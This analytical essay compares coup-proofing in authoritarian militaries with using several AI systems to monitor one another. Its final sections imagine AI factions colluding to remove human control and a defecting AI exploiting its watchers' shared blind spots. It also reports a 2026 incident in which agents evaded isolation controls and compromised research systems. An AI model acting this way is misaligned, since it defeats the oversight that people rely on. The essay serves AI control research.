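Paine's *Supporting Information for "Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma"* gives the algebra. In simpler symbols, let p be the chance that a competent military defeats the outsiders if it fights, and v the value it places on keeping the ruler. Let w be the value of its position under the outsiders if it lets them win, and g the share of w that it keeps if it fights and loses. It prefers loyalty to defection if

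p × v + (1 − p) × g × w ≥ w

Suppose p and g are both 0.5. If w is 0.1, because the outsiders would dissolve most of the army, the army stays loyal as long as v is at least 0.15. If w is 0.6, because they would leave the army largely alone, v has to be at least 0.9.

If the outsiders grow stronger, so that p falls to 0.25, then with w at 0.6, v would have to be at least 1.5, which is more than ruling the country is worth in this model. The stronger enemy has made the army less willing to fight for the ruler. McMahon and Slantchev find the reverse because their general cannot avoid the fight and gets nothing if he loses to the enemy, whereas Paine's army can come to terms with the winner.

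Both models could therefore be right, but about different enemies. Paine finds that a competent military will be loyal only against radical outsiders who threaten everyone in the regime. For a guard facing an army coup, w is what the guard would have left if the plotters won. The same consideration made the officer in the earlier example willing to resist.

Paine's results also make the studies of deterrence harder to interpret. As w rises from zero, a competent military at first becomes more likely to attempt a coup, because it loses less if the coup fails. For some values of the other quantities, it eventually prefers to let the outsiders win, and coups stop altogether. But the ruler's chance of survival falls throughout. A researcher who counted only coup attempts could mistake the end of coups for successful deterrence, when the officers were waiting for outsiders to remove the ruler.

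### Whether divided forces defect more

Dworschak tested whether dividing the security forces makes this kind of defection more common, using data on 144 violent and nonviolent mass uprisings in 91 countries between 1981 and 2006. Each of the 928 observations covers one year of one uprising. Part of the army, paramilitaries or police openly joined the opposition in 22 percent of the observations for which the outcome is known.

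Marianne Dahl found more defections where rulers counterbalanced, and Philipp Lutscher found more at both low and high levels of counterbalancing than at a medium level. Dworschak, who built on both studies, argues that a government's reason for dividing its forces matters. A government that fears a coup may limit training and promote officers for their family ties, which leaves soldiers frustrated and less able to win. A government that wants specialists can train and equip each force for its own job. India has a low risk of coups and more separate forces than any other country in his data, and it had no defections during its uprisings of the 1990s.

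His measure of division is

2√j + (s₁² + s₂² + … + sⱼ²)

where j is the number of forces and each s is one force's share of total personnel. A country with a single force scores 3, and a score of 5 takes four or five forces. Unlike the effective number of forces, the index is higher when the forces are unequal in size, because Dworschak takes a small force beside a large one as a sign of specialisation. He then allows the effect of division to vary with Belkin and Schofer's measure of underlying coup risk.

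In an otherwise average country with very low coup risk, moving from a score of 3 to 5 lowers the predicted chance of defection in a given year from 76 percent to 14 percent. The model gives a 98 percent probability that division reduces defection in such countries. At very high coup risk, it gives an 83 percent probability that division increases defection.

These figures come from opposite ends of the coup-risk scale. Dworschak's coefficients imply that the effect changes direction at a coup risk of about 2.6. The average in his data is close to 0 and the maximum is 7.7, so divided forces seem to defect more only in countries at unusually high risk of a coup. But those are the countries most likely to divide their forces because they fear a coup, so the result counts against counterbalancing, though it is less certain than the result in favour of specialisation.

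The data do not record why a government divided its forces, and Dworschak accepts that the number and size of forces may be a poor guide to specialisation. He also calls his strategy for identifying causes weak. The outcome is missing for 336 of the 928 observations, although he reports that the results hold when he leaves these gaps unfilled. The effect becomes somewhat smaller and less certain without India. He counts only forces that openly changed sides, so we can learn little from his numbers about those that stayed in barracks.

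### Relatives and other guards

Rulers have tried to make guards reliable by recruiting them from people who would suffer if the government fell, as Asad did with his Alawite units. In Paine's terms this lowers w, since a guard from a small minority can expect little from rebels who belong to the majority. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, the ruler prefers a general from a privileged group because such a general already benefits from the existing order and has less to gain from a coup.

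But shared fate ties a guard to the regime more than to its leader. If one Alawite general replaced another as president, most Alawite guardsmen would keep their positions. Asad's brother Rifaat and Bongo's cousin Oligui were trusted with guards because they were close to the ruler, which also made them plausible successors.

Kinship had already failed to keep Rifaat loyal when his Defense Companies confronted the regime in 1984. The other counterweight forces deployed in Damascus are the likelier reason he did not take the city, and they were there when a family meeting ended the standoff. Afterwards Asad made Rifaat a vice president, sent him abroad and broke up the Defense Companies.

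Niger also had other armed forces that could have opposed the guard, but they accepted its coup. Asad was free and could give orders, while Bazoum was a prisoner from the first morning. Rifaat also moved more slowly than Niger's guard, so his rivals had time to put troops in the streets before the outcome seemed settled. Singh's account suggests that waiting officers look for a settled outcome. I think these differences matter more than any greater loyalty among Syrian officers, whose motives are hard to know.

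The Syrian guards were less useful against outsiders. In December 2024 rebels entered Damascus almost unopposed by the units that were supposed to defend it, and Asad's son Bashar fled to Russia. This is somewhat awkward for Paine's argument, because Alawite officers had a great deal to fear from the rebels. But many of them could run, and even a poor escape is better than fighting with almost no chance of winning.

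Fighting together may be a better basis for trust than family. Meng and Paine, in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, find that regimes founded by rebels tend to last a very long time. They attribute this to power sharing between the leader and his military commanders, who can trust each other's promises after years of fighting on the same side. This would fit Castro's Cuba, but it would not help an elected president who, like Bazoum, inherits a guard commander from his predecessor.

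### Guarding the guards

A ruler who distrusts his guard can create another to watch it, as Saddam did with the Special Republican Guard. If each force only watches the one below it, nobody watches the top force, and the ruler faces the same dilemma with a smaller group. This may still be worthwhile, because a small force is easier to fill with trusted people, but that force also has the best access to the ruler.

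Syria's guards in 1984 could instead check each other, so no single force was beyond challenge. An example shows when this is an improvement. Suppose each guard independently has a 5 percent chance of turning on the ruler over some period, and a guard that turns succeeds unless other guards stop it. With one guard, the ruler has a 5 percent chance of losing power this way.

With three guards, the chance that exactly one turns is 13.5 percent, and the chance that two or more turn is 0.7 percent. If the two loyal guards always stop a lone traitor, the ruler's risk falls to 0.7 percent. If they stop him only half the time, the risk is about 7.5 percent, which is higher than the 5 percent risk with one guard, because three forces could now overthrow the ruler and his defence against each is unreliable. On these numbers, three guards are safer than one only if the loyal guards stop a lone traitor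 at least about 70 percent of the time.

The assumption that guards turn independently is also optimistic. A grievance such as unpaid wages or a lost war could turn several at once, and a guard that sees another hesitate may hesitate too.

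## The costs: weaker armies and coups that become civil wars

Even a guard that never turns on its ruler has drawbacks. The barriers that keep officers from plotting together also keep them from coordinating in battle, so a divided army may do badly against foreign enemies and rebels. And if a guard resists a coup without defeating it quickly, the coup can become a civil war.

### How division weakens an army

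*Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force* (Powell 2014) describes four ways that dividing the security forces reduces a state's fighting power. Rival organisations refuse to cooperate. Units that have never trained together cannot act together. Purges and political promotions lower the quality of officers and soldiers. Money, weapons and good recruits go to forces that the ruler keeps near the capital.

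Mobutu Sese Seko of Zaire first tried to build a professional army. He sent hundreds of officers to Western military schools and kept patronage politics out of the ranks. But after the army command forced him to withdraw his choice of prime minister, he purged some of his ablest soldiers and promoted officers for their enthusiasm for his government. He also created several guard units and security organisations with overlapping duties. Communication between the services was so poor that the air force accidentally bombed Zaire's own ground troops around the time rebels invaded the province of Shaba in 1977. According to *Trading coups for civil war* (Powell 2014), Mobutu refused to send his better-trained guards to fight in Shaba, and refused again in the first Congo War of 1996–97, which ended his rule.

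Muammar Gaddafi rotated Libya's commanders without warning and did not let the regular army form division-level commands. When Libya fought Chad in the 1980s, officers had to improvise those commands in the field. The Libyans had far better weapons but lost badly. Accounts of the war mention no Libyan tactical counterattacks.

Only some of this damage comes from counterbalancing. Purges and sudden rotations would weaken an army even if it had no rivals. A rival guard takes resources from the army and splits command, and those problems are harder to avoid.

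Preventing coups can directly weaken an army, because some training for battle is also training for a coup. If a tank brigade and an infantry brigade practise moving on a city at dawn, they could use the same plan to seize the capital. A ruler who forbids the exercise for that reason leaves them less prepared to fight together. Drexler's advice to limit communication between AI systems could similarly make them worse at tasks that require them to work together.

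### Losses in battle

Pilster and Böhmelt tested whether this matters in wars between states from 1967 to 1999. They measured how many of the attacker's soldiers died for each defender killed, so an attacker that lost 300 soldiers and killed 100 would score 3. They compared this ratio with each side's level of coup-proofing, measured by its effective number of forces. The ratio should depend on the difference in coup-proofing between the two sides, since an army with poor coordination may still do well against one that coordinates even worse.

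Pilster and Böhmelt found that attackers lost more soldiers for each defender they killed when they had coup-proofed more than their opponents (summarised in Sudduth 2016, *Coup-proofing and civil war*). They attribute this to weaker leadership, less initiative and poorer coordination between units.

The casualty ratio is more useful to a ruler than victory or defeat, which may depend mostly on the size of the armies. But it cannot show that dividing the army caused the losses. Rulers who fear their officers may also have badly educated recruits, corrupt supply services and quarrelsome allies, and their armies would then do badly with or without a rival force.

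The result also has little bearing on small palace guards, which hardly change the effective number and probably take little from the army. If Quinlivan is right about what such guards can do, a ruler may be able to get much of the protection with far less of the harm done by the large militias and second armies that raise the effective number.

Rulers with divided armies seem to behave as if they know the armies are weak. Powell used data on pairs of states from 1962 to 2000 to study who started disputes, counting anything from a threat of force upwards. States at greater risk of a coup started more disputes, which is consistent with rulers using them to distract restless officers. But among states at high risk, those whose militaries were divided among more forces started far fewer. Moving from a low to a high number of forces (the 20th to the 80th percentile) lowered the predicted yearly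 chance of starting a dispute with a given country from 1.1 percent to 0.32 percent. Powell describes this as a fall of over 80 percent, but these figures give about 71 percent.

There may be fewer foreign disputes because the army is too weak to risk in one, or because the ruler feels safe enough at home not to need one. His data do not distinguish between these explanations. Either way, fewer disputes are good for the neighbours and probably for the country's own soldiers. A weaker army is a serious loss mainly when somebody else attacks.

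Brown, Fariss and McMahon (2016), in *Recouping after Coup-Proofing*, argue that rulers who have weakened their armies compensate by forming alliances and pursuing chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Sudduth reports that the paper's global data for 1970 to 2001 support this. These measures may make such a ruler fairly secure against invasion, but they also make him a greater threat to his neighbours.

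### Whether division is the real problem

Caitlin Talmadge's research on authoritarian armies focuses on how they promote officers, train units, organize command, and share information. The number of armed forces a country has doesn't determine how well it does these things.

*Different Threats, Different Militaries* argues that regimes choose their military practices to suit the threat that worries them most. A regime that fears a coup is unlikely to adopt the practices that would make its army fight best, because many of the skills that win conventional wars would also help officers seize power. Even a pressing foreign threat may lead such a regime to change its practices only slowly and partially.

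She compares North and South Vietnam between 1954 and 1975. The two states shared a language and much of their history, so neither easily explains why their armies differed. Sudduth cites earlier work by Stephen Biddle and Robert Zirkle, who found that North Vietnam's leaders felt little danger from their officers and relaxed political control over them. South Vietnam's rulers had good reason to fear their officers. Diem survived the 1960 attempt described earlier, but his generals overthrew and killed him in 1963. The comparison is imperfect because the two sides had different foreign backers and fought for different aims.

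Iraq's war with Iran in the 1980s gives a cleaner comparison, because Saddam Hussein changed his practices partway through. In the early years he promoted officers for loyalty, restricted training and communication between commanders, and sometimes punished competent officers before they could become too strong. His army performed poorly. *Leader Survival Strategies and the Onset of Civil Conflict* (Powell 2017) reports that the Iranians had come within about 100 kilometres of Baghdad by 1986. Saddam saw that if he lost the war, either the Iranians or his own frustrated officers might remove him. He began promoting on merit, let commanders talk to each other and had them train their units seriously. He also expanded the Republican Guard and committed it to battle. Talmadge credits these changes with the rapid improvement in Iraq's performance in 1987 and 1988.

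Saddam did not merge his forces to achieve this. The Republican Guard remained separate from the regular army and became much larger, so Iraq was probably more divided by the effective number of forces at the end of the war than at the start. But it fought better. This is strong evidence that training, promotion and communication mattered more than the number of forces. (Iran was also exhausted by 1988, which will have helped.)

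The political scientist Dan Reiter argues in *Avoiding the Coup-Proofing Dilemma* (2020) that governments can secure political control without giving up military power if they choose their methods of control carefully. Saddam's case gives this some support, since he survived the reforms. The timing is less reassuring, because he made them only when the enemy was close to his capital.

A ruler may be unable to undo coup-proofing in time when a real enemy appears, although the usual defence of the practice assumes that he can. Officers need years of training to work well together, and a ruler who waits for an invasion to begin may not have that long. He may also not recognise that the invasion is a greater danger than a coup until it is too late.

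How much counterbalancing weakens an army may also depend on where it fights. *Capital gains* (2026) examines how counterbalancing changes the relationship between distance from the capital and the effectiveness of government troops. It makes sense to consider distance because a ruler who keeps his best units in the capital loses little of their strength if the enemy attacks there, but nearly all of it if the war is in a distant province.

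### Iraq in 2003 and 2014

Iraq's later defeats are among the most familiar examples of what coup-proofing costs, but other causes explain a good deal of both.

Baghdad fell three weeks after American and British forces invaded Iraq in March 2003. Iraq had a regular army, the Republican Guard, the Special Republican Guard and several militias. According to *Saddam's Delusions* (2006), a study by Kevin Woods, James Lacey and Williamson Murray based on captured records and interviews with Iraqi commanders, Saddam still feared his own officers more than the Americans. He did not allow the ordinary Republican Guard into Baghdad, though its divisions might have made the city much harder to take. Fellow officers thought the commander of the Special Republican Guard got his post because he was Saddam's relative and was neither clever nor brave enough to plot. Commanders hid bad news from Saddam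 because reporting it was dangerous.

Almost any Iraqi army would have lost that war. The invaders controlled the air and could hit tanks and headquarters with great accuracy, while Iraq had lost much of its equipment in 1991 and had been under sanctions for more than twelve years. Better command might have made the invasion slower and bloodier. Judged only on preventing a coup, Saddam's arrangements worked until a foreign army removed him.

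In June 2014, fighters from the Islamic State, the jihadist group then seizing territory in Syria and Iraq, attacked Mosul, Iraq's second city. Reports put the attackers at about 800 and the defenders who fled at up to 30,000, or two full divisions. On paper, the Iraqi army also had an overwhelming advantage in firepower.

Powell traces the collapse to Prime Minister Nuri al-Maliki. From 2007, Maliki took command of the armed forces and brought an American-trained special operations force, which grew from about 4,500 people to 10,000, under his direct control. He also replaced commanders with officers who did not know the areas they were defending. In 2010 he purged dozens of the national intelligence service's most experienced officers and replaced them with loyalists from his own party. In August 2014, after much of the north had been lost, he deployed special forces around the government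 quarter in Baghdad as his rivals pressed him to resign. He left office soon afterwards.

The special operations force may have drawn good soldiers and equipment away from the army, and gave Maliki another reason to neglect the army. But the divisions in Mosul had many other problems. Commanders drew pay for soldiers who did not exist, and after Maliki's fall the new government said it had found 50,000 such names on the payroll. So the true number of defenders was probably much smaller than 30,000. Many people in Mosul also saw the army as hostile, so soldiers could expect little help or information from them. American advisers who might have noticed the decay had left in 2011.

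The counterweight was among Iraq's best forces. It led the recapture of Mosul in 2016 and 2017 and took very heavy losses. Like the Republican Guard in 1987, it could fight well when properly trained and sent to the front. The earlier collapse at Mosul thus seems to show the damage from political promotions and corruption more clearly than any damage from having a separate force.

### Trading coups for rebellions

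A ruler who keeps his best troops at home may also make rebellion easier. Rebels are more likely to fight if they expect to meet a weak army, and a rebellion that begins in a remote province may never threaten the ruler. In his African study, Powell uses the term "risk substitution" for a ruler's choice to reduce the risk of a coup, the danger most likely to remove him, and accept a higher risk of rebellion.

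The study covers 49 African states from 1970 to 2000. Powell defines a civil conflict as any fight between the government and an organised opponent that kills at least 25 people in battle in a year, a much lower threshold than most people would use for a civil war. With other characteristics held at their medians, the predicted risk of civil conflict rises steeply with the effective number of forces. The last column shows the risk over a decade if the yearly risk stayed constant.

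| Effective number of forces | Chance of a new conflict in a year | Chance of at least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 10% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 17% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 28% |
| 4 | 5.9% | 46% |

Powell estimated the statistical uncertainty in seven ways. The result was significant at the 5 percent level in four and only at the looser 10 percent level in the other three.

The conflict data behind these figures include coups that killed at least 25 people. If guards make coups bloodier by resisting them, some of the extra "civil conflicts" in divided states would be coups rather than rebellions. Powell controlled for coup attempts in the same year, but this does not remove such cases from the count.

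In later work, Powell left out bloody coups, after finding 38 of them in the conflict data, and studied 107 authoritarian states from 1971 to 2011. He also asked whether coup-proofing's effect depends on how much the ruler fears a coup. A ruler who feels safe can send his guards to fight rebels, while one who feels threatened keeps them in the capital.

The results fit this idea. More forces went with more civil conflict where the predicted risk of a coup was high, but not where it was close to zero. For a country with an effective number of 3, the yearly chance of a new conflict was 1.5 percent at the lowest coup risk, 2.7 percent when the chance of a coup attempt was 10 percent, and 5.8 percent when it was 20 percent.

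Powell's coefficients also imply that, in an otherwise similar country with a single force, the chance of a new conflict would fall from about 2.7 percent to less than half a percent as the coup risk rose from zero to 20 percent. It is unclear why fear of a coup would make rebellion so rare. Single-force countries with a high coup risk may have strong armies, which frighten both the ruler and potential rebels. If so, some of the apparent harm from dividing the forces would really come from differences in army strength.

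Cause and effect could also run the other way, because governments often create militias and gendarmeries to fight rebels they already expect. Powell uses data on forces from the year before each conflict, but a government may expect the conflict earlier than that.

Mali shows how the two dangers can make each other worse. It had an army of 7,300 and a paramilitary force of 4,800, led by a presidential guard known as the Red Berets. Powell takes the absence of coups between 1991 and 2012 as a sign that this arrangement worked. But the army was losing a war in the north, and its soldiers complained that President Amadou Toumani Touré was not giving them the means to win. In March 2012 a mutiny over the war turned into a coup, and rebels then took nearly half the country. The Red Berets later attempted a countercoup and failed. Powell suspects that the guard contributed to the army's weakness.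 If so, it also contributed to the grievance that led to Touré's overthrow.

### When neither side gives way

In her 2020 book, De Bruin finds that coups are more likely to escalate into civil war where the ruler has rival security forces, because these forces have reasons to keep fighting.

Suppose a coup has a 50 percent chance of success. With the numbers from the earlier example, ordinary officers all stand aside, and the coup ends within hours. But a guard that faces near-certain ruin if the coup succeeds will fight, and the plotters, who expect prison or execution if they surrender, will fight back. Neither side has a reason to stop as long as the odds stay near even.

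Resistance by a rival force can therefore either save the ruler or start a civil war, depending largely on how evenly matched the two sides are. If the guard is much weaker or much stronger than the plotters, the fight ends quickly. This raises a concern about Böhmelt and Pilster's advice, because two equal forces may deter coups best but are also the most likely to fight for a long time if deterrence fails.

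Escalation to civil war is still uncommon. The 38 bloody coups that Powell removed from the conflict data amount to about one in twelve of the coup attempts that Gassebner and colleagues counted over a similar period, and many of the 38 ended long before they could become wars. Countries with several armed forces may also have deeper political divisions, which would make civil war more likely whatever the forces did.

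The Dominican Republic had two coups nineteen months apart that ended very differently. In September 1963, officers including Colonel Elías Wessin y Wessin removed the elected president, Juan Bosch, after seven months in office. No sizable force fought for him, and the coup ended almost at once.

On 24 April 1965, officers rebelled against the government that had replaced Bosch and demanded his return. The government, led by Donald Reid Cabral, fell within a day. But Wessin refused to accept Bosch's return, which would have threatened both him and the force he commanded, the Armed Forces Training Center. The family of the former dictator Rafael Trujillo had set up this elite force, with its own infantry and tanks, to watch the other services. Aircraft attacked the National Palace, and Wessin's tanks tried to enter the capital across the Duarte Bridge, but rebel soldiers and armed civilians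 drove the tanks back. American marines landed on 28 April, and the United States eventually sent more than 20,000 troops. The conflict lasted into the summer and killed thousands of people.

The counterweight only partly explains the difference between the two coups. In 1965 the rebels handed out weapons to civilians, which gave them an army that the plotters of 1963 had never needed. But Wessin's refusal turned a change of government into a battle. It came too late to help Reid Cabral, and the training centre was fighting for its own future.

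### Sudan

Sudan's war shows how long such a force can remain dangerous. In 2013 President Omar al-Bashir's government formed the Rapid Support Forces from militias it had used against rebels in Darfur. Bashir came to rely on them to protect him from his own army. Their commander, Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti, gained his own income from gold and from sending fighters abroad.

In April 2019, after months of protests, the army and the Rapid Support Forces removed Bashir together. They shared power with civilians until they took it back in a joint coup in October 2021. An agreement in December 2022 provided for a return to civilian rule and for merging the Rapid Support Forces into the army. The army wanted the merger to take about two years, and Hemedti wanted ten. Fighting broke out in Khartoum on 15 April 2023. Within two years, the war had driven about twelve million people from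 their homes and brought famine to parts of the country.

Each side accused the other of starting the war, so it is unclear whether either was attempting a coup. But the dispute fits De Bruin's commitment problem well. Once his forces joined the army, Hemedti would have had no way to make its generals keep their promises. Meanwhile, the generals faced a rival army that was still growing. A merger was the obvious way to end that danger, but the prospect of one seems to have helped cause the war.

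By then Bashir had been out of power for four years. The force he had built up had not saved him, and his successors were left to deal with it.

### Losses to rulers and to populations

A ruler can gain from an arrangement that is very bad for the country. Powell counts 210 removals by coup and 28 by civil war. If coup-proofing had halved the first number and doubled the second, the total would have fallen from 238 to 161. Rulers would have been considerably safer, even with 28 more removals by civil war. The figures also leave out rebellions that killed people but did not remove the ruler.

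Siaka Stevens of Sierra Leone, whom De Bruin counts as a coup-proofing success, gave his paramilitary police modern weapons and Cuban advisers and eventually disarmed the regular army. He held power for seventeen years and retired peacefully in 1985. Six years later rebels invaded from Liberia, and the war that followed killed tens of thousands. Corruption, diamonds and Liberian support all contributed, but Powell finds it unsurprising that a state with such a weak army became vulnerable to rebellion.

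Losing a war abroad can also harm a ruler less than it harms his people. Sudduth describes research suggesting that rulers of heavily coup-proofed states have less to fear from defeat because their officers are in no position to punish them for it. Saddam stayed in power for more than a decade after his defeat in 1991. The soldiers who died in Kuwait and the people who lived under sanctions afterwards suffered much more from it than he did.

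The two interests can also diverge when a guard resists a coup. In the earlier example of ten attempts, counterweights that provoked no additional attempts cut the number of successful coups from five to three, so two more rulers stayed in power. Suppose the counterweights also raise each attempt's chance of becoming a civil war from 2 percent to 6 percent. If a civil war kills 20,000 people and any other attempt kills 20, the expected number of deaths across the ten attempts rises from about 4,200 to about 12,200.

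The population has more at stake than deaths, however. A successful coup can replace an elected government with a brutal one, whose victims would not appear in that calculation. When nobody fought for Bosch in 1963, few people died, but Dominicans lost the president they had elected, and the attempt to restore him led to the war of 1965.

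## Whether different AI systems are independent of each other

A presidential guard can check an army because it has its own commander, recruits its own soldiers and would itself lose something if the army took over. Plotters can sometimes overcome this separation, as the Baathists did when they won over the commander of Iraq's Republican Guard in 1968, but it takes effort. By contrast, two AI systems may share almost everything except their names and jobs.

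### Command, recruits and interests

An AI system's closest equivalent to a chain of command is its operator, the company or office that gives it instructions, holds its passwords and can switch it off.

For AI systems, training takes the place of a security force's recruitment. A developer trains a base model on a vast amount of text and then trains it further to behave in particular ways. Most of the model's abilities and blind spots come from these two stages.

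Interests are harder to match, because a developer may not know which outcomes its AI system acts as if it were pursuing.

The table ranks five ways of separating AI systems, from least to most independence. The order is based on a judgement about where flaws come from, not on measurement.

| Arrangement | What differs | What the systems may still share |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model, one operator | Tasks and instructions | Everything learned in training |
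| Copies of one model, different operators | Passwords, permissions, the people in charge | Everything learned in training |
| Different models, one developer | Size, some of the later training | Data, methods, staff, sometimes a base model |
| Models from different developers | Staff, methods, most later training | Public text, published research, sometimes a base model |
| Different developers, mostly separate data | Nearly all of the training | Whatever the task itself rewards |

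Copies of one model can still catch some of each other's mistakes, because a model's output is partly random. But any flaw that training left in one copy is in all of them. The last row would give the most independence but is the hardest to arrange, because a capable language model needs an enormous amount of text, and most of what exists is available to every developer.

This ranking applies to AI systems that go wrong by themselves. Against human plotters, separate operators matter much more.

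### A conspiracy of few minds

One argument against AI counterweights is that copies of a model could conspire with less risk of exposure than the same number of people. A large human plot may involve thousands of people, any of whom might refuse, boast or inform. If a plot needs 1,000 soldiers and each independently has a 0.5 percent chance of exposing it, the chance that at least one does is over 99 percent. If 1,000 copies of a model would all make the same choice, the chance of exposure is still 0.5 percent.

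AI systems can be more alike than any two people, because software can be copied exactly, while every brain grows separately from genes and experiences that vary. The cost of training also makes AI systems more alike. Training a leading model is so expensive that a developer does it rarely and then uses the result everywhere. Companies will want specialised versions too, but it is cheaper to build them on a common base and share what each one learns with the rest.

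Models within one company may also become more alike over time. If AI systems write the company's code, protect its network and help train its next models, a model with bad aims could pass them on. A developer that began with several different models might then end up with several that share the same bad aims.

Systems from different developers would then be a handful of factions. Five parties can often negotiate a secret bargain, which would be very hard for thousands of strangers. The factions might agree to remove human control and share what they gained, especially if their aims were closer to each other's than to ours. A faction with a big enough lead could act without a bargain, or could break into its rivals' systems and make their models resemble itself.

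AI factions wouldn't have to get along to take over. Spaniards fought each other during the conquests of Mexico and Peru, and the Aztec and Inca empires still fell to them.

The bargain is the least certain step in this argument. Having few parties makes an agreement easier to reach, but it does not ensure that they will keep it. After Iraq's 1968 coup, for example, the guard commander's partners turned on him. An AI faction that helped remove human control would have similar reasons to worry about its strongest partner. It might be able to check whether its partners will keep their promises in ways that officers cannot, but that is speculation.

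The argument also leaves out an advantage of similarity, which is that identical systems are less likely to produce any defector at all. Suppose each of 1,000 AI systems has a 0.5 percent chance of turning against its users. At least one will almost certainly turn if the systems are independent, but if they are so alike that either all turn or none do, there is a 99.5 percent chance that none will. A thousand varied systems are therefore more dangerous than a thousand identical ones if a single defector could cause a catastrophe. Variety is an advantage only if one system can do only limited harm by itself and the others can stop it.

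### How often models make the same mistakes

Nobody has measured whether different AI systems would defect together. Researchers have measured whether language models make the same mistakes, which is a narrower question. Shared mistakes matter for watchdogs because two systems with the same blind spots will miss the same defections, even if both are loyal.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a ranking run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. It also compared 71 models on 14,042 questions from Helm, a ranking run at Stanford. Two accurate models will often agree because both are right, so Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two picked the same wrong answer.

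When both models in a pair answered a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face questions, they matched 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance. Some of this similarity probably comes from the questions, since good exam questions have wrong answers that look right, and people who had studied from different books would fall for the same ones. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats every wrong answer as equally tempting.

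On Helm, two models from the same company agreed only 2.2 percentage points more than two from different companies. But the regression implies that two models that were both one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more than two average models. On the Hugging Face questions, sharing a developer added 6.6 points, sharing a base architecture added 7.6, and the same difference in accuracy added about 5. A government that buys the best model from each of several developers may therefore get models whose remaining mistakes are unusually similar.

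Company names can also mislead a buyer who wants models that make different mistakes. When one of Google's models and one from a company called Writer both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.87 percent of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

A simulated job market better illustrates how this affects a group of systems. Twenty models rated 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, and each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model rated highest. If 20 firms chose independently, 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interviews. When the 20 firms used different models, about 20 percent got none, roughly the share expected if there were only five or six firms choosing independently. Some applicants may have been unsuitable, so shared error may be only part of the explanation.

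The same simulation provides a rough check on the table's ranking. If every firm used the same model, 75 percent of applicants would get no interview. Firms excluded somewhat more applicants when they all used models from one company, or when each used a recent model from a different company, than when they picked models at random. Kim and colleagues describe both differences as fairly small compared with the effect of using a single model. So most of the benefit came from replacing copies with different models, and using different companies added less than one might expect.

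Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that corrects for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models are each right 90 percent of the time on questions with two possible answers. If their mistakes were independent, they would agree on 82 percent of questions, because both would be right on 81 percent and both wrong on 1 percent. If they agree on 91 percent instead, that is 9 points more than expected out of a possible 18, so their similarity score is 0.5. The score is 0 for independent models and 1 for identical ones. The full measure also accounts for how confident each model is in each answer.

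Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its own group. The more capable the models were, the more similar their mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, which include most deployed models.

Both studies used models that existed by early 2025, and developers have since released far more capable ones. If the trend has continued, today's leading models make fewer mistakes, but a larger proportion of those mistakes are shared. The trend may not have continued, because developers now put much more effort into later training, where their methods can differ. Answering a multiple-choice exam is also very different from catching an AI agent that is hiding a theft of passwords. The exam results are a reason to doubt claims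 of independence, but we can't use them to estimate how often two watchdogs would miss the same plot.

### Judges that prefer similar models

Developers already use some language models to grade other models' work, which is closer to what a watchdog does. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the written answers that 39 models gave to 8,707 difficult questions. The judges did not see the correct answers.

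Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Part of this correlation is fair, since a good judge will tend to resemble good models. But when Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, and was generally weaker for larger judges.

For example, a large Qwen model judged that a much smaller Qwen model had answered 71 percent of the questions correctly, and that a model from Meta's Llama family had answered 67 percent correctly. When the two judged models took the questions as a multiple-choice test, the small Qwen model scored 41 percent and the Llama model scored 51 percent.

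An AI watchdog might approve another model's dangerous change to some software without anything like loyalty to that model, because it would have made the same change itself and failed to recognize the danger. Kim and colleagues point out that a model used as a judge will mark a wrong answer as correct if it would give that answer itself. In their data, judges inflated other models' scores in this way, especially those of models from the judge's own company.

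### Three watchers

Shared blind spots can cancel most of the benefit of having several monitors. Suppose three AI systems watch a fourth, and each misses 10 percent of the fourth's attempts to defect. If their mistakes are independent, 0.1 percent of attempts get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

Now suppose that each of the three watchers still misses 10 percent of attempts, but a shared flaw blinds them all in 5 percent of cases and their other mistakes are independent. About 5 percent of attempts would then get past all three, fifty times as many as if all their mistakes were independent. Adding three more watchers with the same flaw would barely help. About 5 percent of attempts would still get past all six, compared with one in a million for six independent watchers.

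A developer who tested the watchers one at a time would get the same result in both cases. To see the difference, the developer would have to test all of them on the same staged defections and count how many get past every watcher. Out of 1,000, about one would get past three independent watchers and about 50 would get past three with the shared flaw. However, people can stage only the defections they have thought of, and the most dangerous shared flaw may involve a kind they haven't.

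A watcher that is different can be worth having even if it is bad. Replace one of the three with a watcher that misses 20 percent of attempts but does not share the flaw. All three now miss about 1 percent. On these numbers, an unrelated watcher is a better third choice than another of the same kind unless it misses more than 95 percent of attempts. A human inspector or a simple alarm that counts how much data leaves a building might easily qualify. (The calculation ignores false alarms, which a poor watcher may produce in large numbers.)

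How much variety matters depends on the job. In the simulated job market, firms collectively made the best hires when they used recent models, which were more accurate than randomly chosen ones but also more alike. Accuracy can matter more than variety there because firms care about the quality of an average decision. Variety matters more in a watchdog scheme, which must guard against the rare case that every watchdog misses.

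An AI system that meant to defect would look for the cases its watchers miss. If it resembled the watchers, it might find those cases by considering what it would fail to notice itself. The reasoning above doesn't account for this, because it treats missed attempts as chance.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised parts of both OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's. OpenAI then let three outside researchers, two from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, examine what the agents had done, and they published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

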